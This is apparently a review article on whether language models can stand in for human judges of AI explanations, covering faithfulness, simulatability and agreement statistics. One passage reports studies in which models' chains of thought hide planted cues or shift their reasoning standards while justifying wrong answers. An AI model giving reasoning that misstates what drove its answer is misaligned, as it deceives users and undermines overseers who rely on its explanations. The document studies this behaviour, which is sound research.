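# Language models as stand-ins for human judges of AI explanations

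## What a model judge is asked to do, and what would count as replacing a person

Explainable AI research tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. It produces explanations of, for example, why a program turned down a loan application or why a chatbot answered yes. To test an explanation, researchers have traditionally shown it to people and asked them to rate it or use it. Many now give that task to a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text that writes replies to written prompts. Such a study involves a target model, which is the AI system whose behaviour needs explaining, and a model judge, which is the language model that reads the explanation in place of a person and rates it or uses it to make predictions.

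*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), which brought counterfactual tests to free-text explanations, gives an example of why the judge's task is hard. When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich) in Casablanca, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country, that people there do not commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. The facts are right and the conclusion follows from them. But when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered no, although anyone relying on its explanation would have predicted yes.

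An explanation is plausible if it reads as convincing, whether or not it is right about the target model. It is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the target model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew much the same distinction and complained that researchers often conflate the two. The Casablanca explanation is clearly plausible, but whether it is faithful is harder to settle. If the scarcity of pork had produced the first answer, it ought to have produced a yes about pork belly too, so the contradiction counts against the explanation. It isn't conclusive, because GPT-4 might have reasoned from the scarcity of pork for the first answer and from something else for the second. The explanation would then be faithful to the first answer but useless for predicting the second.

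That usefulness as a guide is called simulatability, which is how well a reader of an explanation can predict what the target model will do. The pork belly question is a counterfactual, a changed version of the original input for which the reader must predict the model's answer. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed simulation tasks of this kind for human readers. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, gave the counterfactual task its present form, in which people predict the output on an edited input. A faithful explanation can still fail such a test. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model's raw weights, the numbers that define its computation, which are perfectly faithful even though no person could use them to predict what the model will do.

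Researchers rely on prediction because they have few alternatives. As Karvonen, Ong and colleagues point out in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation against them. Researchers can instead edit the input and see whether the behaviour changes. In one of the paper's cases, Google's Gemma-3-27B described a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. This is good evidence that the names caused the error, but it covers only one edit. Other tests of faithfulness rest on other assumptions. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), their conclusions can vary across tasks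 and models.

The explanations come in several kinds. A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, and a post-hoc explanation is a justification written after it. Both are self-explanations, because the target model is explaining its own answer. A feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the answer. LIME, a widely used method, samples variations on an input, fits a simple linear model to the target model's outputs on them, and reports the linear model's weights as the scores. Researchers can also turn such scores into sentences, as in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which compares those sentences with self-explanations as aids to prediction. Other explanations describe the network's internal parts. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its description might read "active on names of cities". A sparse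 autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into a larger set of features, each of which needs a similar description.

A chain of thought can be plausible without being faithful, even though the model writes it before its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct choice always had the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position, wrote detailed justifications even when it was wrong, and never mentioned the ordering. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. This account comes from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a 2025 review by Barez, Wu and colleagues, which also covers newer models. When researchers planted an answer in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The review also estimates that about a quarter of 1,000 recent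 papers using chains of thought treated them as a way of interpreting the model, which it argues is unsafe without further verification. Planted cues are an artificial test, though, and rates of unfaithfulness are much lower on ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) counted contradictory answers to pairs of reversed questions and found unfaithfulness in about 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

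### Two jobs for a judge

The case for replacing people is mostly practical. Hase and Bansal ran their tests in person with 32 trained undergraduates, paid them $15 an hour, screened them for understanding, and collected over 2,100 responses. Even so, once the responses were split across five explanation methods and two kinds of data, the margin of error on each method's effect was about 9 to 13 percentage points, and most of the effects were indistinguishable from zero. Experts are even scarcer than trained undergraduates. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* that studies of medical AI need clinicians, who have little time, and that laypeople are a poor substitute. A language model can answer the same questionnaire thousands of times for little money.

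Researchers who study how far to trust the result are fairly cautious. Hullman (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, accepts that simulated participants (models prompted to answer as a participant in a human study would) are useful for exploration. But making them look interchangeable with people, for instance through better prompting, doesn't provide the statistical guarantees normally required to confirm a hypothesis. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, expect simulation to complement user testing, not replace it.

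Researchers use model judges for two different jobs, and each has its own test of success. One is to predict what a human reader would understand from an explanation, or whether it would convince them. The other is to detect whether the explanation is faithful. Suppose an explanation is plausible but false, and nine readers in ten believe it. A judge that rates it true has predicted the readers correctly but failed to detect the falsehood. A judge that rates it false has detected the falsehood, but a developer who used that judge to forecast users' reactions would wrongly expect them to disbelieve the explanation, and so conclude that it is harmless.

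High agreement with people, the usual evidence for a model judge, therefore supports using the judge only to predict readers' judgements. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that human judgement has no place in evaluating faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and anyone else can say only how convincing it is.

They also argue that measuring whether people perform better with an explanation doesn't show whether it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the target model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. The example is contrived, but it shows that an explanation can be useful without being faithful.

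Their argument is about people, but it also applies to a model judge that is given only what a person would see. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The answer was no in 198 of 200 responses. When they reversed the question, the correct answer was yes, but 126 of 200 responses still said no. In the pair of responses they print, the reasoning in the first compares hemispheres, while the reasoning in the second is that "south of" means little for places on different continents. A judge shown only the second response could spot a mistake in geography, but would need both to see that the standard had changed and the answer had not. A judge can catch some unfaithful explanations just by reading them, such as one whose steps contradict its conclusion, but in a case like this the evidence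 is not in the explanation itself.

The wording of the question also matters. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested explanations of denied requests, for which one can check whether changing exactly the facts an explanation names would get the request allowed. Three model judges rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on several questions. When asked whether the stated reasons were true, they gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5, and these ratings barely separated working advice from useless advice. Their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen explanation with working advice gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen one with useless advice, was between 0.56 and 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5. When asked whether the named changes would work, the same judges scored between 0.67 and 0.97. The judges may have been right about the reasons even where their scores were low, because each denial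 had several reasons and an explanation can name a true one but still give advice that fails. Rating whether an explanation is correct is therefore a poor substitute for asking whether its advice would work.

### Three standards of replacement

Even if the model only has to predict readers' judgments, "the model can replace people" might mean three different things, and studies sometimes reach opposite conclusions only because they use different meanings.

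The most demanding in everyday use is the same verdict on each item: where a person calls an explanation clear, so does the judge. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues call this absolute alignment. Raw percentages of agreement flatter a judge here, because two raters will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. In the form set out in *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification*, it is

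$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. A kappa of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

Suppose a person calls 50 of 100 explanations clear and 50 unclear, the judge does the same, and the two agree on 60. By chance they would both say "clear" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of items and both say "unclear" on another 25%, so $P_e$ is 0.5. Kappa is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.2, meaning that agreement exceeds chance by only a fifth of the maximum possible amount.

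Lopsided ratings make the problem worse. Suppose both raters call 90 of the 100 explanations clear and agree on 86. Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22. So 86% agreement can reflect hardly more shared judgement than 60% did. Lopsided ratings aren't unusual, given how many explanations the judges of denied requests rated 4 or 5.

People disagree with one another, so the sensible target for a model's kappa is the human level rather than 1. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of models that grade the accuracy of answers, averages each model's kappa with three human annotators and compares the result with a human-to-human figure of 0.801. A model that passes on one set of items may fail on another. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators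 when validating medical concepts, but 0.24 after the researchers altered the concepts. Neither paper is about explanations of AI behaviour, but the drop is a reason to include misleading explanations in any set used to validate a judge.

A looser standard asks for the same conclusion from a whole study. If people find explanation type A more helpful than type B, simulated participants should as well, and their individual answers may differ. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues call this general alignment. Kenny and colleagues work out when it can hold. Write the model's average score for an explanation type as the human average plus an error. If people score type $i$ above type $j$, the model is certain to keep that order as long as

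$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

where $\epsilon$ is the model's error and $\mu$ the human average. Two badly calibrated thermometers can still tell the warmer room from the colder one, provided that their errors differ by less than the rooms do. One of the human studies they reran taught people about blood alcohol limits, and accuracy was 63.6% with counterfactual explanations and 61.4% with causal ones. A model that scored 20 points too high on both would rank them correctly. A model with errors of 0 and 3 points could get the order wrong, although it is far closer to the human scores.

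If a model judge agreed with human judges on every item, the study would reach the same conclusion, but high agreement does not guarantee this. If the model's few mistakes all favour one type of explanation, they can reverse a close ranking. Conversely, a model with a kappa of 0.2 may rank explanation types correctly because its errors average out. Such a model could help a researcher choose between two methods but would be bad at filtering individual explanations.

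The remaining standard is that adding an explanation changes the model's judgement in the same way it changes a person's. This matters because two readers can reach the same verdict even though one would have accepted the answer anyway and the other was persuaded by the explanation. To isolate the explanation's effect, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, hold an image, a question and a proposed answer fixed and vary only the explanation. In their opening example, adding one moves the judge's verdict on a wrong answer from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. An experiment like this measures how far a model judge shifts. To replace people by this standard, the judge would have to shift as far as people given the same materials, and in the same direction.

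For prediction tasks, the corresponding measure is simulation gain, which is a reader's accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) computes it for both people and model judges. The subtraction is needed because a reader can often guess the target model's answer from general knowledge. Hase and Bansal also balanced the items between ones the target model got right and ones it got wrong, so that knowing the true answer didn't help, and they made readers predict on every item. A negative gain means the explanation misled the reader, as the Casablanca explanation would mislead anyone inclined to guess no about pork belly.

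An explanation can help a person and a model judge by different amounts even when both read it well. Suppose it raises a person's accuracy from 55% to 70% and a judge's from 80% to 85%. The judge is more accurate both with and without the explanation, but it gains 5 points and the person gains 15, partly because the judge had less room to improve. A researcher who used the judge's gain to estimate how much the explanation helps people would get a third of the true figure.

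## People and models predicting behaviour from the same explanations

The most direct test of a model judge is to give a person and a model the same explanation and ask each to predict what the target model will do next. Chen and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as target models, and later researchers have mostly adapted their method. The 2023 study used StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps of factual reasoning, and Stanford Human Preference (SHP), which asks which of two replies to an online post is more helpful. For each item, the target model gave an answer with a chain of thought or a post-hoc explanation.

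### Readers who had to follow the explanation

To turn an explanation into a test, Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write follow-up items, ten per explanation for StrategyQA and six for SHP. The prompt asked for items on which a reader of the explanation could confidently guess the target model's answer. A reader then went through them and either predicted an answer or marked the item as impossible to predict, which happened with about 41% of the StrategyQA follow-ups. The researchers discarded those, put the rest to the target model, and computed what they call simulation precision:

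$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\left[h_e(x') = o_{x'}\right]$$

Here $C^*$ is the set of follow-ups for which the reader could make a prediction, $h_e(x')$ is the reader's prediction for follow-up $x'$ after reading explanation $e$, and $o_{x'}$ is the target model's actual answer. The bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. If the reader could make a prediction for six of ten follow-ups and five of those predictions are correct, precision is 5/6, or about 83%. Unlike simulation gain, precision doesn't include a comparison with predictions made without the explanation.

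Annotators disagreed about which follow-up questions they could predict the model's answers to. In one case the target model explained that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. The follow-up question was whether turtles can outlive sharks. Some annotators thought the explanation was enough to predict the answer, since it showed that the model compares lifespans. Others objected that it gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks.

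Chen and colleagues therefore defined the task as logical entailment, so annotators were to predict an answer only if the explanation implied one. They could use common knowledge to fill gaps, but had to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant. If the target model's explanation includes the claim that omnivores can use chopsticks, an annotator who knows that pigs are omnivores must predict that the model will answer yes when asked whether pigs can use chopsticks.

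The prompt for the model judges included the same rule, to follow the target model's reasoning "even if its reasoning and claims are wrong". It also gave a worked example in which the target model's reasoning puts an elephant's weight at about 1 pound, so the correct prediction is that the model will answer that an elephant cannot defeat a tiger.

Three crowdworkers, each of whom had passed a qualifying exam, annotated every follow-up. Cohen's kappa between the readers came out as follows (GPT-3 is the paper's label for GPT-3.5):

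| Task | Two people | Person and GPT-4 | Person and GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.504 | 0.486 | 0.339 |
| SHP | 0.265 | 0.296 | 0.058 |

On StrategyQA, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. On SHP, it agreed with people slightly better than they agreed with each other, and Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that its predictions were less noisy than people's. They may be right, since two people who both make random errors will agree less with each other than with a reader who makes none. But the difference is only 0.03, and agreement between people was only 0.265, so there wasn't much shared judgement for a model to match. They nevertheless used GPT-4 instead of people for their remaining SHP experiments, and kept human readers for StrategyQA.

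The larger problem is that both kinds of reader were told to follow the explanation. A control condition shows the effect of this instruction. The researchers took StrategyQA questions that the target model had answered correctly and had it write a post-hoc explanation for the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. The drop shows that the measure distinguishes good explanations from bad ones, which is what the researchers meant to check. But with two possible answers, random guessing would have scored about 50%. Readers did worse because they followed, as instructed, an explanation that argued against the target model's own answer. Readers who were free to doubt the explanation might have ignored it, reasoning that a capable model probably knows the right answer.

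The kappa of 0.486 is decent evidence that GPT-4 could work out what an explanation implies about as well as a crowdworker. It provides very little evidence about whether GPT-4 would doubt the same explanations a person would, because two readers who both follow a false explanation will agree and both be wrong.

Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were, meaning how factually correct and coherent. Each question had four explanations (a chain of thought and a post-hoc explanation from each of two target models), and the researchers checked whether the more plausible of the four also had higher precision. They found almost no correlation, with a Pearson coefficient of 0.012 and a Spearman coefficient, which uses only the rank order, of 0.021. Annotators' plausibility ratings correlated with each other at 0.388 and 0.376, so noise in those ratings can't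 explain so low a correlation. Noise in the precision scores might explain part of it, because each score rests on only a few follow-ups. Still, if the result is roughly right, a model judge could reproduce people's plausibility ratings perfectly and give almost no information about which explanations lead to correct predictions.

Yes/no prediction doesn't work for longer outputs, because no reader could guess the exact wording of a summary. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead split each explanation into atomic units, single pieces of information such as "the key event". A reader checks whether each unit appears in a new input and then whether it appears in the target model's output for that input. Precision is the share of units that appear in the output. The tasks were summarising news articles and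 answering health questions from a Taiwanese website. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the outputs, the explanations and the new inputs, split the explanations into units, and served as the model judge. The human readers were two groups of three students from a language-processing lab, who needed no medical training.

On news, the average kappa was 0.54 between two students and 0.61 between a student and GPT-4 Turbo. On health questions, the averages were 0.74 and 0.65 respectively. Agreement between students varied widely on news, from 0.35 for one pair to 0.71 for another. On health questions, all three pairs of students fell between 0.73 and 0.76, while GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with each student ranged from 0.54 to 0.74.

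These results are respectable, but the task is fairly easy. To check whether "persistent nasal discharge" occurs in a text, a reader has to understand the text but doesn't have to form a view of the target model or decide whether to believe its explanation.

By the students' checks, precision for news was 0.81 with chains of thought and 0.89 with post-hoc explanations, while for health questions it was 0.51 and 0.59. Limpijankit and colleagues argue that the target model did depart from its medical explanations, because precision rose to 1.00 when they gave it the explanation while it wrote the new output. The medical figures are less reliable, because students found that GPT-4 Turbo had split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, against 96% for news, and that only 52 of the 90 new medical inputs contained every unit they should have.

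The researchers then used GPT-4 Turbo instead of the students to do all the checking for three other target models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. With chains of thought, news again scored well above health questions for every model. With post-hoc explanations, the gap remained for Claude and GPT-4 but not for Llama, which scored 0.66 on both tasks. On news, post-hoc explanations had scored higher than chains of thought when students did the checking, but with GPT-4 Turbo chains of thought scored higher for all three models. The target models had also changed, so the change of judge may not explain the reversal, but the automatic results would have been a poor guide to the human ones on this point.

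### Readers who could guess freely

Hong and Roth, in January 2026, came closer to what a replacement study needs, because they measured simulation gain and their human participants did not have to follow an entailment rule. The participants were 28 student volunteers. Most used language models frequently, but only two had in-depth knowledge of explainable AI. They saw 50 StrategyQA questions with GPT-4's answers and predicted its answers to seven follow-up questions for each. They then repeated the task with GPT-4's explanations. Each time, they had to choose yes or no, even if they had no idea, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

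Language models wrote three of the seven follow-ups, using the prompt of Chen and colleagues. The other four were controlled edits that swapped a key term for a synonym or a broader word, changed a quantifier such as "all" to "some", added background facts, or reversed an assumption behind the question. In an example of the last kind, GPT-4 had said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley, and its explanation mentioned their shape and weight. The follow-up question was whether the Oscars could replace the pins if they were modified to meet bowling pin specifications.

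People were far more confident in their predictions with the explanation than without it, but hardly more accurate. Accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, equivalent to getting 222 of 350 follow-ups right instead of 215, while mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Some of either rise might come from seeing the same question a second time, since people always saw the version without the explanation first.

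The average gain was small, but it varied by type of follow-up. Accuracy rose by 6 points on follow-ups with added background and by 4 points on those with a swapped term or a reversed assumption. On the three sets of model-written follow-ups, it was about 0.53 both before and after, so people showed no benefit on the kind of test that Chen and colleagues introduced.

Participants also wrote down how they had made each prediction, and their notes suggest why only some explanations helped. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that the reader could apply to the follow-up. For example, one participant read that certain programmes provide free or reduced-price school lunches to eligible students, and inferred that few students in the US have a guaranteed lunch. Explanations didn't help when the follow-up changed a condition they had not addressed. Some did harm by including a persuasive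 detail that had no bearing on what GPT-4 would answer. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, a participant reasoned that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs. In such cases, people had been right using a simple rule of thumb and switched to a wrong answer after reading the explanation. Hong and Roth don't count these cases, so we can't tell how often this happens.

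For the model judges, Hong and Roth used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the weaker one and GPT-4.1 as the stronger. Averaged over three target models, explanations raised their accuracy by about 0.30 and 0.15. People had seen explanations from GPT-4 only, so the fair comparison uses only the judges' results for GPT-4, averaged here over the seven kinds of follow-up and both kinds of explanation:

| Reader | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | Share of follow-ups answered | Accuracy when answering |
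|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.02 | all | 0.61, then 0.63 |
| Weaker judge | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 53%, then 84% | 0.84, then 0.86 |
| Stronger judge | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 65%, then 82% | 0.84, then 0.87 |

When the model judges gave an answer, explanations raised their accuracy by only 2 or 3 points, similar to the gain for people. Their overall scores rose about eight to fifteen times as much as people's, mostly because they refused to answer less often when they had explanations. People had to guess, but the judges could decline, and the scoring counted every refusal as a wrong answer.

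These results don't show that the explanations helped people and the model judges equally. The judges answered many more follow-ups after reading the explanation and stayed just as accurate, so they probably did learn something from it. As a rough correction, if the judges had tossed a coin whenever they refused to answer, the gains would be about 0.15 for the weaker judge and 0.09 for the stronger, roughly half the published size. Both are still well above the 0.02 gain for people, although the judges' figures come from a larger set of questions than the 50 that people saw.

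Explanations made both the judges and people more willing to commit to an answer. The judges refused less often, and people reported more confidence. The judges' extra willingness was justified because their accuracy held up, but people's mostly wasn't. A researcher using either judge to predict people's responses would have expected a large improvement in understanding and missed the overconfidence.

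Individual predictions didn't match well either. Hong and Roth report that the weaker judge's predictions agreed with people's 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them, while the stronger judge's agreement averaged 56.6% in both conditions. These figures are not corrected for chance. If people and judges both split their answers evenly between yes and no, 60% agreement would correspond to a kappa of only 0.2.

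The breakdown by type of follow-up deserves less trust than the averages. After reading explanations, people answered 82% of the follow-ups with added background correctly, and GPT-4.1 answered about 83% of such follow-ups correctly in the full dataset. If both were that accurate on the same yes/no questions, they would agree on at least about 65% of them, but the reported agreement is 48%. Either GPT-4.1 did much worse on these 50 items than elsewhere, or one of the figures is wrong.

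### Repeating the first answer

A reader can do fairly well without thinking about the explanation, by predicting that the target model will repeat its first answer. In Hong and Roth's data, this rule would have been right about half the time on model-written follow-ups, and 60% to 65% of the time on those with a swapped term, a changed quantifier or added background. Many participants wrote that they had used a rule like this, and their accuracy followed a similar pattern, at about 53% on the model-written follow-ups and 76% or higher on the other three types.

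Hong and Roth measured this habit, which they call anchoring, by counting how often a judge's prediction for the follow-up matched the target model's original answer, before and after the judge read the explanation. With GPT-4's explanations, the rate fell by less than 10 points in nearly all conditions. The fall was much larger where GPT-4's original answer had been wrong, at 20 to 30 points for both judges on model-written follow-ups. On the edited follow-ups, the average fall was only around 5 points.

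They interpret this as a corrective effect, in which explanations help a judge move away from a mistaken answer. But the judge's job is to predict the target model, not to answer the question correctly. If GPT-4 gets something wrong once, it may well get it wrong again, and then repeating the error is the right prediction. The effect was also not general. When the stronger judge read post-hoc explanations from Llama 3.3, it repeated wrong answers slightly more often on five of the seven kinds of follow-up. The analysis has no matching measurement for people, so it can't show whether explanations make them less likely to repeat wrong answers, as they sometimes do for judges.

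### Fluency and the model judge

In Hong and Roth's human study, a persuasive detail could mislead a reader. Their follow-up paper from June 2026, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, is relevant to whether fluent wording affects a model judge's predictions. It has no human participants, and they call it an open question how closely a model judge's results track human understanding.

The target models were three small open-weight models answering questions about Wikipedia passages, and the judge was GPT-5-mini. For each answer, the researchers took the part of the passage with the highest attribution score and worded it as an explanation in several ways. In one, a fixed template quoted the most influential sentence in full after saying that the model mainly relied on it. In another, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the same evidence as one smooth sentence. The judge predicted the target model's answer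 to another question about the same passage, and the score was the percentage of exact matches.

The plain template raised the score by 9.9 to 16.9 points, depending on the target model. The fluent rewriting raised it by only 1.7 to 2.4 points. Post-hoc explanations added 2.8 to 4.5 points, and chains of thought added 18.4 to 24.0. This seems encouraging for the use of model judges, because fluency alone added little to the score.

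However, the rewriting changed more than the style. In one example, the quoted sentence states that Arthur Woolf invented a method of reducing heating and cooling in 1804 and patented an engine in 1805. The rewritten version mentions only the patent, so it would not help a judge with a question about 1804. The prompts printed in the paper contain the questions and the target model's answer but not the passage, so a quoted sentence seems to have given the judge part of the text it was missing. For one target model, even a randomly chosen sentence raised the score by about 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the most influential sentence.

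The results for chains of thought were similar. Llama's chains of thought improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but they also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three quarters of the benefit therefore probably came from information about the passage rather than about how Llama in particular behaves. A human reader who had the passage would already have that information and might gain far less. The experiment shows that fluent wording doesn't make up for missing content when a judge has to predict something, but not whether fluent wording would make a judge believe a false explanation.

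The researchers repeated the Llama part of the experiment with a second judge, DeepSeek-R1. It also gained most from chains of thought (17.9 points) and very little from the fluent rewriting (0.6). Yet the two judges gave the same prediction only 14% of the time with rewritten explanations and 53% of the time with chains of thought. Two model judges can therefore produce similar rankings of explanation types while disagreeing on many individual items.

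*Investigating LLM-as-a-Judge for Explanation Evaluation* (Urban, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Vienna, reports a less favourable effect of fluency on a judge. Urban gave Selene-1-Mini, an 8-billion-parameter model that its developers trained to evaluate text, a news article and five one-sentence summaries, and asked it which summary came from the target model, DistilBART. The judge also saw three examples of DistilBART's work. The other four options were summaries by two other models, the human-written summary of the article, and a human-written summary of a different article.

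The judge picked the right summary 6.4% of the time on one set of articles and 6.2% on another, when random guessing would have given 20%. A judge that simply found the task difficult would score near 20%, so a score this low means it was choosing on some other basis. It picked the summary by Llama-3, the most fluent and detailed of the five, more than 80% of the time. Adding feature attributions to the examples made no meaningful difference, with accuracy between 4.2% and 8.6%. When Urban labelled Llama-3's summaries in the examples as not the target model's work, accuracy rose to 11.4%, but the judge still chose Llama-3's summary about 74% of the time.

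Selene-1-Mini derives from a Llama model, so it might favour summaries written by other Llama models. To test this, Urban removed the Llama-3 summary from the options. The judge then chose the human-written summary about 42% of the time and DistilBART's 32%, with chance at 25%. Urban concludes that a preference for good writing matters more than a preference for related models, which seems right, although the test doesn't rule out that both play a part. In one case the judge correctly described the target model's style as concise and straightforward, but then credited those qualities to the Llama-3 summary to justify choosing it, which the evidence didn't support.

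The judge was a small model run at reduced numerical precision, and it is much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The fluent text was also one of the options it chose between, not an explanation it was given. But a judge that picks the best-written option when asked for the most characteristic one is risky to use in a study where explanations differ in how well they are written. Nobody gave the task to people, who might do the same.

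Urban also summarises a 2025 experiment in which Wang and colleagues compared 38 human judges with GPT-4o and Mistral-7B on explanations of a program that classifies iris flowers. The models did well on subjective ratings such as understandability and usefulness, but fell short on objective measures. GPT-4o was equally accurate with and without an explanation, whereas Hong and Roth found large gains from explanations. This difference suggests that how much an explanation helps judges depends heavily on what they can work out without it, and on whether they may leave questions unanswered when they don't have it.

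### Which standards the studies meet

| Study | Same verdict on each item | Same conclusion from the whole study | Same shift when an explanation is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Near human level for GPT-4, under the rule to follow the explanation | Not tested | Not tested |
| Limpijankit and colleagues | Above human level on news, below it on health questions | Partly, with different target models | Not tested |
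| Hong and Roth | No | Only that explanations help on average | Same direction, very different size |
| *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* | No human readers | No human readers | No human readers |
| Urban | No human readers | No human readers | No human readers |

People and models agreed well on single items only in tasks that left little room for judgement. When Hong and Roth let people guess freely, agreement dropped to a level that chance could largely explain. They also gave people and model judges different instructions, so the drop doesn't only reflect differences in how people and models think. A cleaner test would require the model judges to answer every question, or allow people to decline.

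Hong and Roth mainly asked which kinds of follow-up best reveal how useful an explanation is. People gained most on follow-ups with added background. With GPT-4's explanations, both model judges gained least on those follow-ups, and the stronger judge gained almost nothing because it could already predict most of the answers without help. People's gains differed little between kinds of follow-up, and a gain of 6 points on 50 items is only three more correct answers, so the human ranking might not hold in a larger study. But on these data, a researcher relying on either judge would have discarded the follow-ups on which explanations helped people most.

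## Human studies of explanations rerun with simulated participants

Researchers can test whether simulated participants lead them to the same conclusions as people by putting the questions from a finished human study to language models and comparing the findings. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues did this in 2024, and Kenny and colleagues credit them with the first proof of concept for studies of explanations.

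### The original experiment

In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) asked whether people find counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones. A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change, while a causal explanation names a feature of the actual input as the reason for the decision.

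Their first experiment had 177 participants. About half learned about SafeLimit, an app that decides whether a person is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The others learned about ChemSafe, which decides whether a chemical is safe to handle. Both apps used the same cases and the same logic, but ChemSafe had technical labels, so participants had little prior knowledge to draw on. For example, a full or empty stomach became a "PNEC rating".

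Each participant read 16 cases with the app's decision and an explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 how helpful each explanation was. In the counterfactual groups, an explanation might be that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more. In the causal groups, it would be that she was under the limit because she drank little. Participants then predicted the app's decision in 16 new cases, this time without explanations, and rated their confidence in each prediction. For each measure, the researchers tested for an effect of explanation type, an effect of domain, and an interaction between the two. That gave nine outcomes:

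| Measure | Counterfactual or causal | Familiar or unfamiliar domain | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Counterfactual higher | Familiar higher | Not significant |
| Prediction accuracy | Not significant | Familiar higher (66% against 56%) | Not significant |
| Confidence | Not significant | Familiar higher | Not significant |

Only one of the four significant results is about the type of explanation. People found counterfactual explanations more helpful, but they predicted the app's decisions no better after reading them.

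### Seven models in place of 177 people

Bombassei De Bona and colleagues reran this experiment with language models, using three short prompts to ask for a helpfulness rating, a prediction and a confidence rating. The prompts didn't describe a person for the model to imitate. The seven models were small and large versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2, plus Mistral 7B, Mistral Nemo and GPT-4o mini.

People carry over what they learn from the first 16 cases to the next 16, and the researchers tried two ways of reproducing this. In the version with memory, the model had access to all its earlier cases and answers. In the version without memory, it handled each case separately, but the prompt for each prediction included the first 16 cases as solved examples. The researchers also either averaged several runs into one simulated participant or counted each run as a separate participant.

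The best models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, reproduced six of the nine outcomes. GPT-4o mini's answers only partly met the assumptions of the statistical test, so the researchers draw no strong conclusions from its results. All seven models did best on the prediction task, where Qwen 2 72B matched all three outcomes, and worst on confidence. The researchers suggest that a model's reply is its most probable answer and doesn't measure how certain the model is.

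Larger models weren't always closer to people. Qwen 2 72B was much closer than Qwen 2 7B, but Llama 3 8B was closer than Llama 3 70B. Memory made results more variable, though usually closer to the human ones overall. Averaging over runs improved the match in 11 of 14 comparisons and left the other three unchanged.

Seven models, two memory settings and two ways of handling runs make 28 versions of the study, and the researchers needed the human results to tell which versions came closest to them. Someone testing a new type of explanation wouldn't have those results. They could reuse the settings that worked best here, but one study is little evidence that those settings would work best again.

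### What six out of nine is worth

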